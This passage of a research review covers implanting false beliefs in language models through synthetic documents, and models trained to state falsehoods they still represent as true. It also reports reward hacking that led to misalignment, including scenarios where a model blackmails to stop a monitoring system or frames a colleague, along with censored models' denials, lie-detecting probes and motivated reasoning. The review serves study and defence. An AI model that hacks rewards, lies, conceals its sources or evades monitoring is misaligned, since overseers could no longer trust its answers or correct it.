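Slocum and colleagues found that a model learned more from documents that agreed with the universe context and stated the claim directly. The documents' realism mattered little, and rewriting them to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference.

Consistency also explains a correction to the earlier work. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened the implanted beliefs. They later found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

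Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. More variety hardly changed answers to direct questions, but it made models much more likely to use the claim in tasks and indirect reasoning. A developer who checked only direct questions would therefore miss most of the benefit of variety, and could mistake a claim the model only repeats when asked for one it also uses in its reasoning.

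Models generally began to believe the false facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, though egregious facts required more. Across three model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on documents with a notice at the top stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice listed which parts were false. The warnings weakened the model's belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on its belief in other false claims, even though it could easily identify the documents as false when asked.

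An instruction to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and began each conversation with a system prompt in which they told the model that the facts were false but that it must act as if they were true. When they later removed the prompt, the model didn't believe the facts. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. This works only if the prompt is present during training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, by contrast, used an instruction to generate false answers, then deleted it before training on those answers.

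### How suddenly an answer flips

Comparing a model before and after training doesn't show how it got from one answer to the other. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested models repeatedly during training. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 52 simple facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck. For each fact, they generated texts in the style of news reports, forum posts, encyclopedias and so on, and in some of these they replaced the right answer with a wrong one ("ball"). They measured a model's preference as

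$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^{+} \mid x) - \log p(y^{-} \mid x),$$

where *y*⁺ is the right answer to question *x* and *y*⁻ the wrong one. A negative value means that the model prefers the wrong answer.

When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from the right answer to the wrong one without becoming less sure in between. In belief revision terms, this resembles replacing a claim more than removing it.

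A model's preferences usually stayed level for a long stretch of training and then flipped within a few checkpoints. When the model was trained only on false texts, the first clear shift came after about 1,000 steps. A developer who stopped just before a flip might conclude that the training had failed.

Churina and colleagues then located the change inside the models by measuring which answer the activations favoured at each layer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the preference for the right answer collapsed mainly in the last dozen of its 36 layers. They also copied activations from the original model into the same place in the retrained one, a technique called *activation patching*. Copying the activations of a single late layer restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases, but it worked less well when the retrained model preferred the wrong answer more strongly.

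Patching partly reverses these flips, which shows that the layers after the patch could still turn the right information into the right answer. That doesn't mean the retrained model still knew the truth, because the right information came from the other model's activations. Churina and colleagues take the concentration in late layers as evidence that training overwrote the facts, but it could also mean that training changed how the model puts its knowledge into words.

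Churina and colleagues also prompted the models to justify their false answers. Early in training, one model gave helium's atomic number as 4 and justified this with the claim that helium has four protons, which is false but supports the answer. After more than 1,000 steps, the model still gave the wrong answer, but its explanations broke down into loops and fragments. The researchers see this as a sign that training had rewritten the model's representations. It looks at least as much like general damage, since the training text contained only these 52 facts. The models also got worse at following formatting instructions, and their scores on a common-sense test fell sharply. Training on true texts alone lowered those scores much less, so the falsehoods caused some of the damage.

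### Neighbouring and unrelated claims

Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts affected distant reasoning, but they checked less closely whether claims that shouldn't have been affected stayed the same. Another researcher tested both by implanting three of Wang and colleagues' egregious facts in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the cake errors, the facts were that astronomers had found a new dwarf planet in 2024 and that the results of sums depend on where you are. For each fact, the researcher used a truth probe to score 20 claims that the fact makes more likely, their negations and a set of unrelated claims. A model that believes in the new planet, for example, should become more confident that schools have updated their science curricula.

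This is how the average probabilities changed:

| Implanted fact | Model | Target claim | Claims it makes more likely | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake errors | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake errors | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Variable mathematics | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
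| Variable mathematics | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The larger model accepted the cake errors without becoming more confident in their implications. The smaller model's confidence in the related claims changed, but so did its confidence in the control claims, so some of the change may have been a general disturbance. Only the mathematics claim clearly affected related claims in both models. The planet results are little evidence either way, because both models already gave the planet claim a probability of at least 0.85.

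The spread looks weaker here than in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the two experiments measured different things. A probe scores a single statement, while in Slocum and colleagues' tests the model wrote a full answer, so it could state the false fact and then reason from it. Writing out the edited fact first had similarly helped GPT-J link facts in the MQuAKE tests.

Training on false facts also made it harder for the probe to tell plain truths from plain falsehoods. In the larger model, the average gap between its scores for obviously true and obviously false statements fell by about 0.15 from 0.88. Training on neutral conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems, which contained no planted falsehoods, lowered it by 0.13, so the drop may come largely from narrow or unfamiliar training text.

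An implanted subject can also become too prominent. Without the tag and the web pages, one of Slocum and colleagues' models brought up the drug from its implanted fact when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. When asked whether it held any surprising beliefs, a model often named the implanted one, because the synthetic documents had so often described the claim as surprising. The model mentioned the fact about equally often whether the researchers said its recent training had been on true or false information. This suggests that the model could identify the subject it had been trained on, but not that it knew the claim was false.

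### One model that accepts any claim it is given

Document training normally takes a new training run for each false fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe whatever they put in a marked slot in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in the slot, and then filled the slot with facts the model had never seen in training.

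A response counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the slot or the prompt, even in the chain of thought. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of facts raised the rate by about the same amount. Using more than about 100 documents per fact raised it little further.

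Part of this rise comes from the model no longer mentioning where it got the claim. In a smaller run, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of its responses, but in only 8% did it do so without citing the prompt. After training on 40 facts with 500 documents each, these figures were 57% and 32%. An answer that begins "according to the facts provided" makes its source clear, but the trained model sometimes presented the claim as its own knowledge, invented an authority for it and dismissed the truth as outdated.

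On questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates, the new model scored close to models trained on each fact separately, except for events after the cutoff. It was easier than those models to talk out of a claim. Sutradhar and Roger also added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing its source, which raised some of the scores further. But this trains the model on what the test measures, and they acknowledge that the model may have learned to hide the source without believing the claim any more than before.

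They therefore also looked inside the model with a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that a middle layer's activations are pushing the model towards. They counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output while the model wrote its answer. In the original model, a false fact in the slot produced many of these words. In the trained model, it produced about as few as a true fact did. This is evidence that the trained model doesn't internally mark the claim as false as it writes. The test wouldn't detect a model that represents falsehood in some other way, or one that has learned not to evaluate whatever appears in the slot.

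The slot had one clear advantage. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether various things were real or fictional and calculated

$$\text{separation} = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{real}} p(e) \;-\; \frac{1}{24}\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{fictional}} p(e),$$

where *p*(*e*) is the probability that the model gives to *e* being real. A model that always tells the two apart scores 1, and one that can't tell them apart at all scores 0. The fictional items included Hogwarts, which the model knew from its original training, and names it could never have seen, such as the "Ondari River". Models trained in the ordinary way on 10,000 documents about one false fact lost much of this ability, while the model with the slot kept most of it. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics didn't reveal the difference, because neither kind of training lowered them noticeably.

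A model's belief about a control claim, such as the boiling point of water, could stay the same while the model becomes more likely to accept that invented things exist. The controls would reveal this damage only if some of them were about made-up people and places.

### A belief that passed the tests but failed in later training

All the tests so far examine a model without training it further. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether an implanted belief would affect what a model learned in later training. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. Earlier researchers had found that models that learn to do this can become misaligned in unrelated ways. They had also found that *inoculation prompting*, which means training with a system prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable, largely prevents this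 misalignment. Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief implanted beforehand would protect a model in the same way.

After training on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, Llama 3.3 70B passed a set of tests largely adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. It described reward hacking favourably, held to this view in debates, and rated its own hacking more positively than the original model did.

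They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong test cases, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could still earn reward by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers into its code. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, eight of which came from conversations with an automated auditor. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role.

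The belief did not protect models from becoming misaligned. Models that learned to hack without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for misalignment, while those that had been trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55. There were only five runs without the documents and four with them, but the ranges don't overlap. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of five and four, only the actual one gives a difference this large, so the probability of getting it by chance is 1/126, or about 0.008. Models with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

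The documents caused some misalignment before any hacking, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but excluding that scenario didn't change the overall result. The document-trained models also learned to hack sooner. That didn't reinforce the hacking more, because this kind of training relies on differences between a model's attempts at the same problem, and those differences disappear once every attempt hacks successfully.

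Jose and Stastny ran a control experiment to check whether documents could influence later learning at all. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as *consequentialists*, who judge actions by their results. Learning to hack doesn't normally make this model more consequentialist. But when the model was first trained on these documents, it gave clearly more consequentialist answers to moral questions after it learned to hack, though not before. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from documents about how a developer wants its model to behave. Two models with identical later training adopted different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

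Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association between two ideas more easily than they can override one. The original model did not link reward hacking to consequentialism, so the documents could create that link. But it already linked reward hacking to bad behaviour, presumably from a vast amount of ordinary text, and the documents changed what it said about hacking without breaking that link. They may even have strengthened the link by discussing reward hacking and alignment together so often. Similarly, edits in the earlier negation tests also made the new answer more likely after the word "not".

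The control experiment supports this explanation but doesn't establish it. The two sets of documents differed in subject and length as well as in whether they had an existing link to overcome. Jose and Stastny point out that their main documents also added a link between reward hacking and helpfulness, so the distinction is a simplification. A cleaner test would first implant a link between hacking and consequentialism, then try to remove it with further documents. The experiments used only one model and one set of programming problems, and much more document training might have worked.

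The result also may not show that the belief was shallow. An inoculation prompt is present while the model learns to hack and absent when researchers test it for misalignment, so the model can learn to restrict its hacking to contexts with the prompt. Slocum and colleagues' instruction to pretend may have worked for the same reason. A belief stored in the weights is present in both situations, so it can't serve as such a cue. A model might therefore sincerely believe that hacking is acceptable and still become misaligned, because reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise the reward regardless of what the model believes.

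Even so, a developer can't rely on a belief to guide what the model learns in later training just because it passes every test now. Rejecting 350°F means overriding an existing belief, so the cake model is closer to the case that failed than to the one that worked. Its developer could check by fine-tuning it further on genuine bread recipes that never mention cakes, then asking about cakes again. If the model returned to 350°F, the earlier tests would have missed how easily the old belief could return.

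## When a model denies what it still represents as true

If a developer trains the cake model on bare answers like "450°F", without documents that explain them, the model may learn to give that answer while still representing 350°F as true. Researchers have deliberately produced this kind of assertion without belief by training models on answers the models represent as false. Chinese developers appear to have produced it too, in models that deny politically sensitive facts.

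### Ignorance, refusal, role-play and lying

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define almost the same thing as a *knowing falsehood*. A model *M* produces one when its response *r* asserts at least one statement *s* that it believes to be false:

$$\mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C) \quad \text{for some } s \in \mathcal{S}(r).$$

Here *C* is everything that comes before the response, including any chain of thought, and 𝒮(*r*) is the set of statements the response asserts. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, and *s* can be true. For example, a model that believed the correct temperature was 450°F would produce a knowing falsehood by telling a user 350°F.

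Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a model believes a claim if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if they can prove the model had to learn it to do well in training, or if the model's answer changes when they remove whatever was pushing it the other way. The last test is hard to apply to a trained denial, because the pressure comes from the weights and can't be removed by editing the prompt. With the cake model, a researcher would have to ask in a way the training didn't cover, such as through the smart oven's settings file.

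A model might also answer 450°F because it never learned the right temperature. Pan and Xu (2026) raise this possibility for Chinese models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Decades of censorship have kept material about protests out of the Chinese text that developers train on, leaving gaps in the models' knowledge. Training text can also change a model's answers. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text. The original model described China as an autocracy, while the retrained one described it as democratic. The retrained model may have been sincere, but we can't tell from its answer alone.

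A model that refuses to discuss a subject asserts nothing about it. A model can also let a falsehood pass without having learned to deny the truth. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3.5-9B on 300 false premises. The model corrected 134 of them when they appeared alone but not when they appeared inside a larger task. So a cake model that formats a recipe card giving 450°F without comment has not necessarily learned to reject 350°F.

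In role-play, a model says things it doesn't believe, but it says them as a character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical people such as Charles Darwin, then tested it on false claims those people would have accepted. On a truth probe's scale, where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, training moved the claims up by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended them 14.2% of the time. These models were still prompted with the character's name during testing, whereas a trained denial appears when the model speaks as itself.

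Lying is the hardest to distinguish. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a model's false statement as a lie if the model believes the statement is false when making it. They point out that a model fine-tuned to say the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn the answer as a reflex, with no internal sense of saying something false. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does rather than what it believes, which is a reason to expect reflexes. A reflex counts as assertion without belief if the model still represents the truth somewhere. To call the answer a deliberate lie, one would also want evidence that the model uses that representation to hide the truth.

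Cooney and colleagues built models that show evidence of holding a belief they deny. They trained one to believe that its user is a woman and to deny knowing this. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the answer and should deny it, then did so. They also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

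### Training on answers the model disbelieves

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wanted to know whether training a model to assert things it disbelieves changes its behaviour elsewhere. They used questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. Before training Qwen3.6-27B, they had it write a wrong answer to each question and then rewrite that answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels.

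One of their examples, written by a smaller model, is about where to go to see the Eiffel Tower. The answer is Madrid at the first level, London at the third, and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" at the fifth. London isn't obviously more wrong than Madrid, so the middle levels may be rough, but the two ends of the scale clearly differ.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each level of error in each subject, and further copies on correct answers for comparison. They then asked the models two sets of questions unrelated to the training, one from the original work on emergent misalignment and one from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on the mildest errors in mathematics, and over 60% of the time after training on the worst.

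In every subject, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became. The correlations were above 0.8 on the first set of questions and above 0.7 on the second. With only five levels per subject, anything else that rises with wrongness would correlate about as well. The small losses in general knowledge and instruction following didn't grow with wrongness, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers also repeated the experiment on a smaller Qwen model and Gemma-4-31B.

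They measured what the trained models believed by comparing three things on questions held back from training:

| Measure | How the researchers took it | Result after training on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | The model answers freely, and another model rates the wrongness | About as wrong as the training answers |
| Answer probabilities | The model picks from six options, the truth and one error from each level, with the letters rotated so that position can't matter | The model still prefers the true answer |
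| Truth probe | A classifier reads the model's activations for true and false answers | The worse the errors in training, the less well the probe tells that kind of error from the truth |

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement *internal inconsistency*. It increased with wrongness, as misalignment did. The multiple-choice result seems to show that the models assert things they don't believe. But they were trained to give wrong answers in sentences, never by letter, so the behaviour may simply not have transferred to the new format.

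### Twelve facts, each taught in two ways

Developers rarely train a model on thousands of absurd answers, but they do update single facts. The researchers began their second experiment with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly represented as true. These included the result of the Brexit referendum, Germany's cannabis law, and facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean. For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that made sense whichever version of the fact was true, such as a request to plan a weekend in Paris for someone living in London.

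They then had the model write false answers under two different system prompts:

- For the *instructed-false* dataset, the prompt told the model to answer questions on the subject incorrectly, always on the basis of one false claim, and never to acknowledge that the claim was false. In the Brexit case, the claim was that Remain had won by 52% to 48%.
- For the *immersive-false* dataset, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true, along with what had followed from it, and told the model that it knew this to be so.

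As in the first experiment, they deleted the prompts before training, so any difference between the two methods could only come from the answers. The immersive version somewhat resembles synthetic document finetuning, which they did not test.

They measured the *surviving belief in the true fact* with a truth probe:

$$B = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}.$$

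*B* is the average probe score for statements of the true fact minus the average for statements of the false one, divided by the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. The division puts all the facts on one scale. Suppose that, after training, the cake model's probe gave statements about 350°F an average score of 3 and statements about 450°F an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 2 on unrelated prompts. Then *B* would be 1, and the old temperature would still score higher than the new one. If *B* is zero, the two facts score equally, and if it is negative, the false fact scores higher.

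All the trained models stated the false fact. Among those trained on instructed-false answers, the models with more surviving belief in the true fact were more misaligned. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on the original emergent misalignment questions and 0.77 on the UK AI Security Institute's questions. The exception was the model trained on the Pluto fact, which was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict.

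The immersive-false answers caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. For the mitochondria fact, the two methods tied on the UK questions, but the immersive version did better on the other questions. Most immersive-false models had a surviving belief below zero. The gap between the methods was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and was almost zero for three items of political and cultural news, including Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

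Screening the data for harmful content wouldn't have caught the problem. Two automated filters flagged at most about 2% of any false dataset, but at least three quarters of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice.

### Whether surviving belief causes the misalignment

With only twelve facts, a correlation of 0.77 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.93 if the facts were a random sample. The interval for 0.96 would be much narrower, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues give the same figure when they compare the two datasets with Pluto apparently excluded, so it may leave out the fact that fits worst.

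The facts also differ in more than how much belief survives. The largest ocean appears in training data far more often than a recent piece of news, so a model's belief about it is harder to dislodge. A false answer about the ocean is also more blatant. Training a model on blatant falsehoods might teach it to act like someone who lies and so make it misaligned. Surviving belief would then correlate with misalignment without contributing to it.

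Comparing the two methods on the same fact deals with much of this. But the answers also differed in wording. A simple program that counted words could tell the two datasets apart 89.3% of the time, and the instructed-false answers scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy for all seven facts the researchers checked. Perhaps a model that is told to lie leaves traces in its answers, and the trained model picks them up. If so, the traces aren't obvious, because the word-counting program's accuracy fell to 59.6%, not far above chance, on facts it had not been trained on.

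Among models with the same surviving belief, those trained on immersive-false answers were still less misaligned, so surviving belief can't be the whole explanation. The remaining difference seems to come from some other protective effect of the coherent story or some other harmful effect of the instructed answers.

Misalignment might also affect the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues tested models that other narrow training had made misaligned. In Llama 3.3 70B, they found that false statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way towards the true end of the scale. The direction in the model's activations that separates truth from falsehood had also turned considerably, so they trained a new probe for each model. This possible effect matters most for the first experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, where misalignment could explain the probe's growing difficulty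 with errors. It is a poor explanation for the second, because making falsehoods look truer would lower surviving belief in the most misaligned models, and the researchers found that it was higher in those models.

A cleaner experiment would vary the model's belief while keeping the training data fixed. Researchers could use synthetic documents to convince one copy of a model that cakes bake at 450°F, then train it and an unconvinced copy on the same instructed-false answers. If only the convinced copy stayed aligned, the other copy's surviving belief in the correct temperature would be a much stronger candidate for the cause of its misalignment. Until someone runs this experiment, the result is best treated as a good reason to check whether a model believes an update as well as whether it states it.

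### Censored models

Chinese regulations issued in 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before public release. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, a 2025 DeepSeek model refused about 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% of responses from models made outside China. The difference in refusals between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology doesn't fully explain it, though the study can't prove that regulation is the cause.

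Some of the inaccurate answers left out the central facts, which is closer to refusal than to denial. Others were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The model might have said this without believing it, but a model that had never read about him might also give such an answer.

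Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, looked for evidence that censored models still represent the truth. They generated 960 questions on 12 censored topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They kept 100 on which Qwen3-32B did badly, and used 90 of these for the main tests. They built an answer key of more than 1,500 facts by collecting claims that recurred across 20 GPT-4.1-mini answers to each question and having a different model check them.

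Qwen3 models often answered these questions falsely but occasionally answered the same ones correctly, which would be unlikely if they lacked the facts. Several kinds of prompting and further training made the answers more truthful, but none removed every falsehood. In the clearest case, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. Across ten answers to each question, the share of facts it got right rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples didn't contain those facts, so the model must already have had them.

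The remaining 27% may include facts the model never learned. The researchers chose questions that the models tended to get wrong, so these figures don't show how often censored models give false answers in general.

A model can also have a fact available without believing it. A model trained on both foreign and official accounts of Tiananmen could perhaps produce either one on request without treating either as true. How a model judges its own answers is therefore better evidence of what it believes.

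### Detecting the denials

Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored models their own answers as though another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models did nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't censored on these topics. So a model that had just given the official account of an event could often identify that account as false. Asking a model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate was less reliable. Qwen3-32B more often labeled true answers inaccurate when asked this way, and the smaller model said its answer was inaccurate more often after true answers than after false ones.

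They also trained probes on pairs of unrelated statements. The model's answer was the same in both halves of a pair, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. On the censored topics, these probes did about as well as self-assessment for the smaller model and worse than self-assessment for the larger one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results by training probes on about 153,000 examples of true and false statements in many other settings. They tested these probes on the same 90 questions and six models, and reported the *AUC*, which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen false answer as more deceptive than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. All four types of probe reached at least 98% on every model except the smallest. The researchers used only answers that a judging model had rated as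 almost certainly false or almost certainly true, so performance on half-truths would probably be lower.

A probe might do well here partly by detecting the phrasing of official statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues ruled this out in another test by comparing two models that denied having the same hidden goal, when only one of them had it. Their probe distinguished the two models' denials with an AUC of 99.5%.

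Results on trained falsehoods have been more mixed. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors based on activations or answer probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that lied because of a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models they had trained to lie, where 0.50 is chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested a probe on seven of those trained models and one of their own. Its AUC was above 90% on five of the eight and 81% and 83% on two more, but only 63% on a model trained to do badly at mathematics. They suspect that this model doesn't believe it has this hidden goal, in which case the probe was right not to flag its denials.

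The easiest of these tests to run on the cake model is to show it the answer "450°F", tell it that another model gave this answer, and ask whether it is correct. If the cake model objects, it has probably kept the old belief. Approval is weaker evidence that the belief has changed, because the training may have taught the model to approve of 450°F wherever the number appears.

### Effects on related history

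Training a model to deny one event does not appear to make it misdescribe similar events elsewhere. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested nine models on matched pairs of questions, such as one about the Tiananmen killings and one about the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Another model scored each answer from 1 for neutral to 5 for pure propaganda. All nine scored about 1 on the Western events, including two Qwen3.5 models that scored 5 on the sensitive questions in Chinese. The models had apparently learned which subjects to distort rather than a general way of excusing governments.

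The boundary can also depend on the language. GLM-Z1, another Chinese model, gave accurate and detailed answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused to discuss some of the same topics in Chinese. Within the Qwen family, the refusal rate on the Chinese questions fell from 25% in a 2025 model to zero in the two 2026 models, while the propaganda scores rose. Counting only refusals would therefore make the newer models look less censored.

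A model may deny some facts about a topic and not others. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) gives two examples from a model with 8 billion parameters. The model strongly preferred the true statement that China's government sent troops against protesters at Tiananmen Square in 1989. It just as strongly preferred a false alternative to the statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. The model may have learned one fact better than the other, but its acceptance that the event happened makes it harder to attribute the second answer to ignorance of the whole subject. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that censorship also varied between topics. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, censored every test question in 66 of 96 categories, but only two thirds of the questions about the Great Leap Forward.

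Frank also found a case in which censorship and knowledge seemed hard to separate. When he suppressed the pattern in Qwen3-8B's activations that marks a question as politically sensitive, the model stopped refusing but rarely answered truthfully. In 39% of its answers it described the wrong event, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and in another 20% it gave the wrong date. Three other models never described the wrong event. Some of Qwen3-8B's answers were incoherent, so the intervention may have been too strong. However, suppressing a different pattern, linked to refusing harmful requests, never made it name the wrong event.

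None of these experiments compares a model before and after its censorship training, so they can't measure how that training affects reasoning about related history. The most surprising sign of a wider effect comes from programming. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek R1 wrote code with severe security flaws 19% of the time, and 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggests that political training may have led the model to associate words like "Tibet" with something bad, as a form of emergent misalignment, but says it lacks the information to know. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results make this a reasonable guess, though they also suggest that misalignment would appear on ordinary prompts.

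A model's chain of thought doesn't reliably show whether it still represents the truth. DeepSeek R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of CrowdStrike's tests, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's answers differed from its reasoning more on COVID-19 and environmental protests than on historical issues. On Taiwan, the reasoning itself can state the Chinese government's position. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes R1's reasoning that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times".

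## When a model reasons towards the answer it was trained to give

Suppose the cake model writes several paragraphs of reasoning and then recommends 450°F. The answer may have been fixed before the reasoning began, so that the reasoning had no effect on it. Or the reasoning may have led to the answer, but only because every step was biased towards 450°F. These two faults require different tests, though researchers often use the same words for both.

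### Biased reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

In *motivated reasoning*, a reasoner works towards a desired conclusion, for example by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. The psychologist Ziva Kunda wrote the classic account of this in people in 1990, and *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A chain of thought is *unfaithful* if it doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer. Rationalisation is therefore always unfaithful, because it gives reasons other than the ones that produced the answer.

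Howe and Carroll point out that reasoning can be biased without being unfaithful, and the reverse. The cake model could show any of four combinations:

| | Even-handed argument | Argument slanted towards 450°F |
|---|---|---|
| The text records what produced the answer | The model weighs recipes against test bakes, and the test bakes decide the matter. | The model dismisses every recipe as old-fashioned, accepts one forum post without question, and so arrives at 450°F. |
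| The text doesn't record it | The model appears to weigh both sides, but would have answered 450°F whatever the evidence. | The model answers 450°F by reflex and makes up a story about sealed batter. |

In the top right cell, the chain of thought faithfully records the model's reasoning, so someone who checked only for faithfulness would find nothing wrong. To detect the slant, a researcher could give the model equally good evidence on both sides and see whether it produces objections only to the evidence against 450°F.

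Researchers test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by changing the fact it gave as its reason. If the model recommends 450°F because home ovens run cool, a researcher can say that this oven is accurate and ask again. *Position* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful, roughly, if the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies when researchers alter the factors it described as decisive.

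### Rewarding one choice and then requiring the opposite

Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B Instruct a habit, then gave it written principles that conflicted with the habit. They did this in five settings:

| What the training rewarded | What the principles later required |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Considering the user's intent and the risks, and avoiding harm |
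| Recommending a safe option with a middling result | Recommending the gamble |
| Recommending the gamble | Recommending the safe option |
| Recommending a smaller reward now | Recommending a larger reward later |
| Recommending a larger reward later | Recommending a smaller reward now |

The model wrote 16 responses to each training question, giving its reasoning before its answer each time. The researchers kept the highest-scoring response as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example. They trained the model on these pairs, generated new ones and repeated the process for ten rounds. In the four settings about choices, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the score.

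They then put the principles in the system prompt and tested the models on about 60 new questions per setting. As training went on, the models followed the principles less and their reasoning became more motivated. In one case, the principles required the choice with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model took the immediate reward. It misread a principle about helpfulness as supporting this choice and dismissed another principle by saying "I may not even need it in a year". In the harmful setting, a model decided that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism.

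In the paired settings, one model was trained to play safe and the other to gamble. Each gave reasons for the choice it was trained to make, so the merits of the options can't explain the slant.

To measure how slanted the reasoning was, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score each piece from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One researcher also scored 50 randomly chosen examples from the eighth round of the setting that rewarded immediate payoffs. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46. In one case, one score was 1 and the other was 5.

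The agreement is good, but it covers one setting and one human rater. The judging model's input also included the principles, so it could often detect that the model being judged was about to break them. It may have given lower scores for disobedience as well as for bad reasoning, and a human rater with the same material could make the same mistake.

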